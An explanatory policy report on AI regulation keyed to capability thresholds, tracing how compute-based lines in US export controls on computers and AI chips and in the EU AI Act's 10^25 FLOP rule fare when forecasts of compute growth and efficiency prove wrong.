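# AI rules keyed to capability thresholds, and what happens to them when forecasts prove wrong

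## How a threshold rule works and what it assumes about the future

Many rules for artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to models that cross a threshold. The threshold may be an amount of computation used in training, a score on a test of some dangerous ability, a sum of money or a number of users. The developer of a model that crosses it may have to notify a government, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft or, in the strictest proposals, stop work. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 computer operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one of 10^26 in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Several AI companies have also set thresholds in their own safety policies.

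Governments have long set thresholds in other fields, usually with little controversy. Setting them for AI is harder because the technology passes any number so quickly. The computation that goes into the leading language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the field. A banking regulator can expect a threshold for total assets to mean roughly the same thing five years later, but an AI regulator can't expect this of a threshold for computation. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore making a forecast, often without writing it down.

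### The parts of a threshold rule

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value on some measure gets more scrutiny. The report gives two American examples. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties, and the Federal Reserve more closely supervises banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

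A working threshold rule needs a quantity to measure, a value that triggers a duty, the duty itself, someone to do the measuring, and a procedure for changing the rule later. Public argument tends to focus on the value, but how much damage a badly chosen value can do depends largely on the other parts.

Bommasani and colleagues identify four things a rule-maker can base a threshold on: the developer's characteristics (such as staff size), the money or computation used to build the model, the model's test results, or its impact (such as how many firms use it). They advise against using the developer's characteristics, because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be small companies by headcount, while a headcount threshold would cover large firms in other industries that are only trying AI out.

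The harm done by a misplaced threshold depends on what the rule requires when a company crosses it. If the company only has to file a notice, the mistake creates some unnecessary paperwork, but if it has to halt a training run, the mistake can delay its work by months, and the pressure to get rid of the rule will be far greater.

Developers mostly do the measuring themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. Bommasani and colleagues warn, based on an earlier AI rule in New York, that a rule may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

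The last part of a threshold rule is the procedure for changing it, which sets who may alter the value, how fast, and whether they may also replace the quantity with a better one. The California group wants it to be possible to change both the value and the quantity, "to avoid ossification".

### Why rule-makers measure a stand-in

Rule-makers care about harm, but nobody can measure a model's future harm directly. They therefore use a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for harm. The usual proxy in AI law is training compute, the total number of operations that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that speed, a training run of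 10^25 FLOP would keep about 5,300 such chips busy for ten weeks. It would take longer in practice, since chips seldom reach their rated speed.

Most of that arithmetic has traditionally gone into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results on tasks. Running the finished model also takes operations, called inference compute. One answer takes far fewer operations than a training run, but a developer can use more compute on a question to get a better answer, and the total grows with use. The law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that a widely used system's inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

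Heim and Koessler, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, made the fullest case for training compute thresholds as things stood in 2024. Researchers had found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its training compute rises, a pattern known as scaling laws, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Training compute is also easy to calculate. A company has to budget for chips anyway, so it can estimate the figure before training starts and know whether the rule will apply. The firm that rents out the chips can confirm the figure. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. A developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which is largely what the regulator wanted.

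Some proxies for risk are better than training compute, but they can't be measured as early. A developer can test a model's abilities only after training it, and can count its users only after releasing it. If a company learns after release that a rule applied to it, requiring careful handling of training data makes little sense. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as a more indirect one. For this reason, Heim and Koessler wanted compute thresholds to serve only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would then undergo capability tests, and the results would determine which safeguards they needed. A threshold based on what a model can do is called a capability trigger. AI companies have paired such triggers with if-then commitments, which are promises to put specified safeguards in place if a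 model reaches a specified capability.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that rule-makers should not use training compute alone to set thresholds. Rapid gains in efficiency might force very frequent updates, training compute does not reflect how people use a model, and developers had begun to shift computation from training to inference.

### The forecasts inside the number

Ansari identifies three assumptions behind the European threshold and calls all of them problematic: that training compute can be measured reliably, that the chosen value separates high-risk models from the rest, and that it will continue to do so as the field advances. The third assumption is a forecast made up of several smaller ones.

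The most obvious assumption is about how fast capabilities will improve. Tests, staff and safeguards have to be ready when models reach the threshold, so the rule-maker must guess when that will be. Even careful forecasts can be wrong. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability, then checked what a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have predicted for the following year. The forecast would have been only slightly too low, even though they had chosen that date as the worst case. They attributed the error to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which arrived that month.

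Setting a danger threshold at 10^25 operations also assumes that a model will keep needing about that much training compute to be dangerous. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Heim and Koessler knew this and expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually.

A training-compute threshold also assumes that capability gains come from more training, because it registers only those gains. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining compute and leaving out the later stages, which usually took around 1% as much compute and, in the largest case they cited for a general model, about 14%. But they noted that improvements made after pretraining could be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. By September 2025, the later stages were contributing more. OpenAI's GPT-5 had used less training compute than its predecessor,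 GPT-4.5, because the company had concentrated on those stages with a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

If the duty calls for a safeguard, the rule-maker is also predicting that the safeguard will exist in time. Training runs can grow a great deal before a hardware safeguard is ready. Ansari collected estimates that meters that count operations on the chip itself would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and a further 4 years to spread widely enough. Even on the shortest schedule, five and a half years, the largest training run would grow about 7,000-fold if it kept growing fivefold a year.

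Finally, the rule-maker makes assumptions about how governments and developers will act. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a state that slows its AI development on its own risks falling behind its rivals, and that governments expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips before it took effect. Developers may respond to a threshold by releasing fewer models above it. Later governments may drop the rule, as happened with Biden's order after about fifteen months.

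### A line at 10^25, three years on

A simple example shows how two of these forecasts can affect a threshold. Suppose the largest training run in the world uses 10^25 FLOP, and a model needs about that much training compute to acquire some feared capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. A legislature sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. For now the threshold is ideal, since it singles out the most advanced models and covers those with the dangerous capability.

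From then on, the compute used in the largest training run quadruples each year, while better methods cut the compute needed for the feared capability by two-thirds each year.

| Years after the law | Largest training run (FLOP) | Needed for the feared capability (FLOP) | The line (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
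| 3 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^25 |

After three years, the largest training run uses 64 times as much compute as the threshold, while a model with the capabilities the legislature feared can be trained with 1/27 of the threshold. The rule therefore no longer singles out frontier models, and it misses dangerous models trained with less compute than the threshold.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold will predictably grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models over 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. They also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. In their median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a threshold that rises with the frontier moves further above the compute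 needed for a dangerous capability. In the worked case, it would reach 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP after three years, about 170 times what the feared capability would then need.

Heim and Koessler saw reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. Rising efficiency was a reason to lower it. Evidence that the models above it were harmless, or a growing number of small developers caught by it, was a reason to raise it. The choice depends on the threshold's purpose, and no single number can serve both of the main ones. A regulator who wants early sight of abilities that nobody has seen before should follow the frontier, which means multiplying the threshold by four each year. One who wants to keep a known danger under watch has to divide it by three each year, and so cover more and more people. Barnett notes that control through compute would probably be infeasible once a single consumer graphics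 chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Researchers combine the two trends in one measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The largest run in year three uses 6.4 × 10^26 operations, but matching it with year-zero algorithms would take 27 times as many, about 1.7 × 10^28. Effective compute in the example grows 12-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a similar estimate. Each year, chips improve 1.5-fold, spending on them grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold, for a combined growth of 11.25-fold, which the paper rounds down to 10. Effective compute would be a better proxy than raw operations, but it is much harder to measure because someone has to estimate the efficiency gain.

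### How well anyone knows the two rates

There is little dispute about how fast training compute is growing. Heim and Koessler used a growth rate of 4 times a year in 2024. Epoch AI now gives 5, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, and lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives 5. Using 5 instead of 4 in the example raises the largest run after three years from 6.4 × 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, which hardly changes the conclusion.

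Estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves vary widely. The standard figure used to be a factor of 3 a year, from work that Anson Ho and others published in 2024 on models up to 2023. Barnett now cites a range of 3 to 60. The upper figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works. That analysis measured how fast the least compute used to reach each level of capability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was 60. Ho and colleagues estimated 6 from three families of Meta's Llama models. In February 2026, Ho reviewed the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of 10.

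Two more recent figures rest mainly on the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a rate of about 3 times a year, inferred from falling prices at a fixed level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools one inference estimate with three training estimates and gets about 2.5. The last column below applies each central figure to the worked case, although a rate for running models is only a rough guide to the rate for training them.

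| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Stated range | Needed after three years, starting from 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | – | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | 10^22 |
| MIRI (overall guess) | 20× | 2× to 200× | 1.3 × 10^21 |

Even the central guesses about how much compute a dangerous model would need differ by a factor of about 500. If the requirement fell by a factor of 60 each year, it would drop to 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP after three years, which one A100 chip at its rated speed could perform in under two days. That is hard to believe, and it is probably an artifact of extending a short trend that far.

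The data are limited because researchers often do not know how much compute went into a model, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend on them. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release, with roughly a fifth of the compute. Naively extrapolating from that pair would imply an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, per year. Some developers also train small models on the output of large ones, and the compute used to train the large model is left out of the small model's total. These small models still matter to a regulator tracking a known danger, because a copied capability is just as dangerous as an original one.

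Efficiency gains may also depend partly on compute growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more the larger the training run: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. In the experiments, a modern transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, small runs benefit less than the worked case implies, so dangerous capabilities would take longer to become achievable below a fixed compute threshold, and a slowdown in compute growth would slow the efficiency gains too. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10^23.

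### What can happen to a rule when its forecast fails

Because forecasts can be this far off, a rule-maker should expect to be wrong and consider what effect the rule will have in that case. There are broadly three possibilities.

Graceful degradation means that a rule still partly works when its forecast is wrong, and that people can correct it with modest effort. For example, a law might require developers to send a one-page notice for every model above 10^25 FLOP. Three years later, the regulator might receive ten times as many notices as it wanted. These would still include the largest models, the extra notices would be little burden, and an official could raise the threshold through a published procedure.

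A threshold rule collapses when its forecast fails and those responsible withdraw the rule, ignore it or change it so that it no longer requires anything. For example, a company might promise to halt training if a model gains a certain ability before a defence is ready. If the ability then arrives early, the defence is late and competitors keep training, the company might remove the promise from its policy.

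Lock-in occurs when a rule stays in force unchanged after the reasons for its threshold no longer apply. Suppose a legislature wants to spare small shops from record-keeping, so it exempts firms with revenue below a fixed amount but doesn't index that amount to inflation. Decades later, almost every shop is over the limit and has to keep records because nobody has amended the statute.

A threshold rule can also cope with forecasting errors in only one direction. The notice law in the first example still covers the largest models, but no one has to send a notice about a model of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP that has the feared capability. The regulator gets no complaints about a threshold that is too high, whereas it hears from the people affected when a threshold is too low.

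## US export limits on fast computers and AI chips

Complaints that it was too low shaped the limit on exporting fast computers, the longest-running computing threshold in American law. The US government wanted to keep machines that could help design nuclear weapons away from countries such as China and Russia, so manufacturers needed a licence to sell those countries any computer above a set speed. American companies and their partners dominated the world market, and they lost time or sales whenever ordinary products exceeded the limit. Between 1993 and January 2002, presidents raised the limit seven times, increasing it nearly a thousandfold.

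### Seven raises in nine years

The US government set the limits in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which exporters calculated from a computer's design without running a program on it. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history for the Congressional Research Service, starts with the 1992 limit. In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, and the table's limits from then on are for the third tier, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel.

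| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Forecast or fact behind the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Only a few supercomputers existed, almost all American |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Newer computers and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Machines of 7,000 would be beyond control by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military (from early 2000) | Eight- and four-processor Pentium machines due in mid-2000 |
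| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Mass-market chips due within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Eight-processor machines of 26,000 due in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | – |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 Itanium chips due in early 2002 |

From 1996 on, officials mostly tried to predict which computers would soon be so common that licensing could not keep anyone from getting them. For the 1996 limits, they relied on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. The study concluded in November 1995 that exports of machines rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could no longer be controlled.

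The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found no empirical evidence for that conclusion. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level their own study called uncontrollable. According to GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), third-tier countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The revised controls sharply reduced licensing, from 395 computer export licences issued in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian, and 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million.

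By October 1999, ordinary chips had passed the military limit. GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999) gives manufacturers' estimates of 2,469 MTOPS for a single Motorola G4 and 2,130 for a single AMD Athlon. An eight-processor machine built on Intel's Pentium III Xeon reached 8,983, more than the old civilian limit. The limits announced that July, 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS, closely followed the 6,250 and 12,251 that Intel expected its four- and eight-processor machines to reach by July 2000.

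The military value of a given computer didn't fall as the limit rose. In 2001, when the limit was 85,000 MTOPS, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. Defense officials said the choice of 190,000 was based on the market and what the administration believed it could control. In terms of the worked example of a fixed line, the government raised the limit to keep up with the fastest computers and stopped monitoring machines it knew to be dangerous.

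Their reasoning was that refusing to sell a machine the buyer can get elsewhere costs the seller money and denies the buyer nothing. But someone has to check what the buyer can get elsewhere, and in 2002 nobody had done so properly. The industry had told officials that servers with 32 Itanium chips would flood the market early that year. For GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), auditors contacted the ten companies that the president's report had listed as makers of such servers. As of May 2002, only Unisys was producing one, and several others had no plans to, for lack of software and customers.

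Unlike most such forecasts, this one expected progress sooner than it came, but nobody lowered the limit again. Commercial pressure had also been weaker than the industry suggested. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and approved 15. The raise left the US limit far above the 28,000 MTOPS still used by the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of 33 countries that coordinates such controls.

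### The statute of 1997

Congress had tried to prevent hasty increases in the limit. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, which it passed in November 1997, required the president to justify each new limit in a report. The report had to cover the foreign availability of the newly freed computers, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security.

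The act also made exporters notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Four departments then had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise this notification level, but the new level took effect only six months after the report. In July 1999 the president could therefore raise the civilian licence limit to 12,300 MTOPS at once, but sellers still had to notify the government of civilian sales above 2,000. Congress shortened the wait in October 2000, and by 2006 it was 60 days.

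Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 computers for export to third-tier countries, 1,924 of them to China. Only 141 had required a licence, which was needed when an export had a possible link to military or weapons work. The act also required officials to visit every computer above the notification level after delivery. In January 2002, about 700 visits were outstanding, including some to computers that were by then too slow to need control.

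The statute delayed changes to the limits, but the reports to Congress lacked the analysis that was supposed to justify the delay. The July 1999 report omitted the effect on national security. The August 2000 report covered 22 military uses, although the study it relied on had identified 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. GAO criticised the December 2001 report on all three required subjects and suggested that Congress consider requiring full compliance before any further change. GAO later closed that suggestion as not implemented.

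It also made the system hard to abolish. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls for lack of a meaningful standard, but kept them because the act required them. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the provisions.

### Replacing the measure

Raising the limit could not solve a second problem, that a machine's MTOPS rating no longer showed how much computing power a buyer could obtain. The limit applied to individual machines, but a buyer could link many small ones into a cluster. A Commerce advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Fifteen months later, the government set its new limit at 28,000. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) quotes a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis warning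 that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

Clusters may not have defeated the limit as fully as that title implies. Experts at Los Alamos said that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand what a manufacturer's software did on a finished machine. In an October 2001 analysis, the Defense Department concluded that clusters did not match stand-alone high-performance computers. The State Department disagreed and considered the controls unworkable. A cluster probably gave a weapons laboratory ample computing power but was difficult to run, so the limit still hindered buyers to some extent.

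MTOPS also ranked single machines badly. It depended heavily on a chip's clock speed and did not account for how fast the chip could fetch data from memory. It overstated the scientific power of cheap chips by up to a factor of two, because it counted the many operations on short numbers that they performed for sound and video. The Stanford researchers called it a poor measure in 1995, but the government was still using it in July 2002, when Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO that replacing it would require a change in the statute.

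In the end the administration replaced the old measure by sending Congress a report under the existing act, after the Wassenaar countries had agreed on a new formula in December 2005. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only floating-point operations on long numbers, the kind that scientific work needs. It multiplies a machine's peak rate by 0.9 if the machine has vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 otherwise. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion actual operations per second, and other machines above 2.5 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, made the change in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The rule justifies the weights by the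 better performance of vector machines on some important applications.

The new measure was better, but the threshold value was again hard to justify. Officials had not documented how they chose 0.75, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Commerce had licensed 29 computers under extensive conditions since the threshold was raised in 2002, and 28 of them would no longer need a licence. The Defense Department replied that a complete list of military uses was impractical because computers had an average life of three to six years.

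The 2006 rule also revealed two forgotten figures, both small cases of lock-in, that had persisted while the main limit changed repeatedly. One control, which applied to countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a chip from 1985. Officials converted this threshold to 0.00001 in the new unit and kept it. Another provision, on how quickly agencies must process applications, still referred to 500 MTOPS because officials had overlooked it in every earlier revision.

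### Chips built to the limit

In October 2022 the bureau began to control exports of the chips that companies use to train AI models. Its rule created one control entry for the chips and another for computers containing them, as Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* outlines. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 on processing performance (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, the standard training chip of the time, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

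The second condition was based on the assumption that a chip with slower connections would be much less useful, since a large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia responded within about a month with the A800, an A100 with its connection cut to 400 gigabytes per second, which needed no licence. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, followed in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software it had written to work around the slower links. V3 was among the strongest openly available models when it came out in December 2024.

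The bureau closed this gap in October 2023, effective 17 November. It dropped the connection speed test and controlled any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. It also introduced a test for performance density, which is total performance divided by the area of the chip. A chip scoring as little as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. Without this second test, a manufacturer could have divided a powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, for the buyer to recombine. The computer limits of the 1990s had the same weakness, because weaker machines could be joined into clusters. Ansari notes that the chip controls still depend on stopping buyers from combining weaker chips or renting strong ones through the cloud, but provide no way to prevent either.

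The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that officials did not give companies more time in 2022 because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and acquire chipmaking equipment. Officials issued the rules first, took comments afterwards, and then spent a year revising the limits with industry advisers. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says the press at the time expected updates at least once a year.

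Nvidia designed another chip to meet the new limits. The H20 scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a second, lighter band of controls began. But it could read its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100, and memory speed matters greatly when a finished model answers questions. The 2023 limits were based on arithmetic performance, so they did not cover the H20's main strength. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to export it, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. By August, officials had begun to grant licences.

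In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* kept the licence requirement but changed how officials judge applications for China. For chips below 21,000 in total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes per second in memory bandwidth, they now decide case by case instead of presuming refusal. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips.

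These values again track existing products. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit. The MI325X scores about 20,900 and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000, just under both limits. By counting memory bandwidth, the bureau has corrected the omission that Nvidia exploited with the H20. The bureau's justification has also changed. In 2022 officials wanted to keep China from advanced computing for military use, whereas the new conditions are meant to ensure that China's capability and supply do not exceed those of the United States.

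### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls from chips to trained models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted destinations and buyers. It also required a licence to export the most advanced models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run a copy. The threshold for weights was 10^26 operations of training compute, the same value that Biden's executive order had used for reporting.

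The bureau based the rule on a forecast that scale would continue to matter. It expected that by the end of the decade leading developers would train models on clusters many times larger than any then in existence. Kumar and Manning estimated that two publicly available models exceeded 10^26 operations in April 2025. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 81, although their count includes models the rule would not have covered.

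The rule exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, even if training the closed model had taken more than 10^26 operations. As open models improved, the rule would have applied only to closed models still ahead of them, without anyone having to amend the threshold. This automated the availability argument of the 1990s and had the same limitation, because a capability does not become harmless when everyone can download it. Someone would also have had to decide which of two models was more capable, which is harder than determining how much compute each had used.

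The rule was never tested. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it called burdensome, and told officials not to enforce it. The forecast had not failed by then, so the withdrawal provides little evidence of how the moving threshold would have performed.

### How long the corrections took

How long the government took to correct an outdated limit depends on how one decides when the limit became outdated. The Stanford study forecast that the civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS would be obsolete in 1997, two years before the government raised it. The manufacturers' figures indicate that an eight-processor Pentium machine could not exceed the limit until October 1999, three months after the raise. The table uses the date of a product or a published finding wherever one exists.

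| Limit or measure | Overtaken by | Corrected | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 MTOPS, military | Single desktop chips, 1999 | Early 2000 | Under a year |
| 28,000 MTOPS | Clusters of 70,000, reported May 1999 | January 2001 | 20 months |
| 85,000 MTOPS | Not yet, except at one company, by May 2002 | January 2002 | Early by some months |
| MTOPS as a measure | Stanford study, November 1995 | April 2006 | Over 10 years |
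| Chip connection speed | A800, November 2022 | November 2023 | 12 months |
| Limits on chip arithmetic alone | H20, designed after October 2023 | April 2025 | Up to 17 months |

Officials usually corrected a limit's value within two years but took a decade to replace the measure it was based on. A new measure took longer because it needed agreement among several departments and then among the 40 countries that belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement by 2005, whereas a new value needed only a presidential report. Even after the Wassenaar members raised the computer limit in December 2009, the president's report on the change did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to the rule reprinted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. After another raise in December 2015, the report took six months, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement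 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

With AI chips, the bureau could act alone and change both the limit's measure and its value in a single rule, which it did in about a year. That was still too slow to stop the sales, because Nvidia had designed the A800 to fall below the original limit and had it ready about a month after the first rule came out. In the 1990s, by contrast, products overtook the limit because computers were improving generally, and the makers asked for a higher one.

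## The European Union's 10^25 training-compute line

The European Commission can revise its compute threshold without new legislation, much as the American bureau could with its chip limits. It has had this power since August 2024 but had not used it when it began enforcing the rule on 2 August 2026. The threshold dates from December 2023, when the EU's institutions agreed on the AI Act. Since then, the largest known training run has used about 50 times the threshold amount of compute.

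### From the threshold to a classification

The threshold applies to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all providers of such models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

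Providers of models with what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations and have a model recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

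The legal test for this class is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which legislators defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these before training, so under Article 51 the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them.

Before training begins, a provider estimates the total compute the model will take. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, stating the figure and how it arrived at it. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its usage in case the total exceeds it.

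When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that the model is an exception and does not belong in the class. It must provide evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the duties apply while the Commission considers the case. Planned safeguards do not count, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the class on the day the provider is told, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

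The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark performance, and the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The remaining criteria concern reach, and the law presumes a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation only after six months and with new evidence, according to the European Commission's summary in *Article 52*. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it current, subject to trade secrets, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article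 52*.

The meaning of "the most advanced models" changes as models improve, and the Commission has confirmed that it does not have a fixed level of capability in mind. The class therefore moves with the frontier, while the threshold above which a model is presumed to belong to it stays at 10^25. A compute threshold can be used to spot new abilities early or to keep monitoring known dangers, and legislators chose the first. A model with an ability that alarmed people in 2024 could fall out of the class a few years later simply because other models had overtaken it.

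The third paragraph of *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does so by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. Legislators gave two examples of developments that might require a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it lets more developers afford large runs. The article sets no date for a review, so the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

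### Counting the operations

A provider may estimate its compute in either of two ways. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that speed they reach. At a realistic 40% of peak speed, the ten-week run of 10^25 operations in the earlier example would need about 13,250 A100 chips instead of 5,300.

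The second method estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of text it trains on. For a standard language model, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (word fragments). Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold.

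Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting pretraining and leaving out the later stages. The Commission instead asks providers, as a general rule, to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including reinforcement learning and the generation of private synthetic data (training examples that another model writes). A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. This broad definition has proved a good choice because developers have shifted so much effort into the later stages, but it still excludes the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions.

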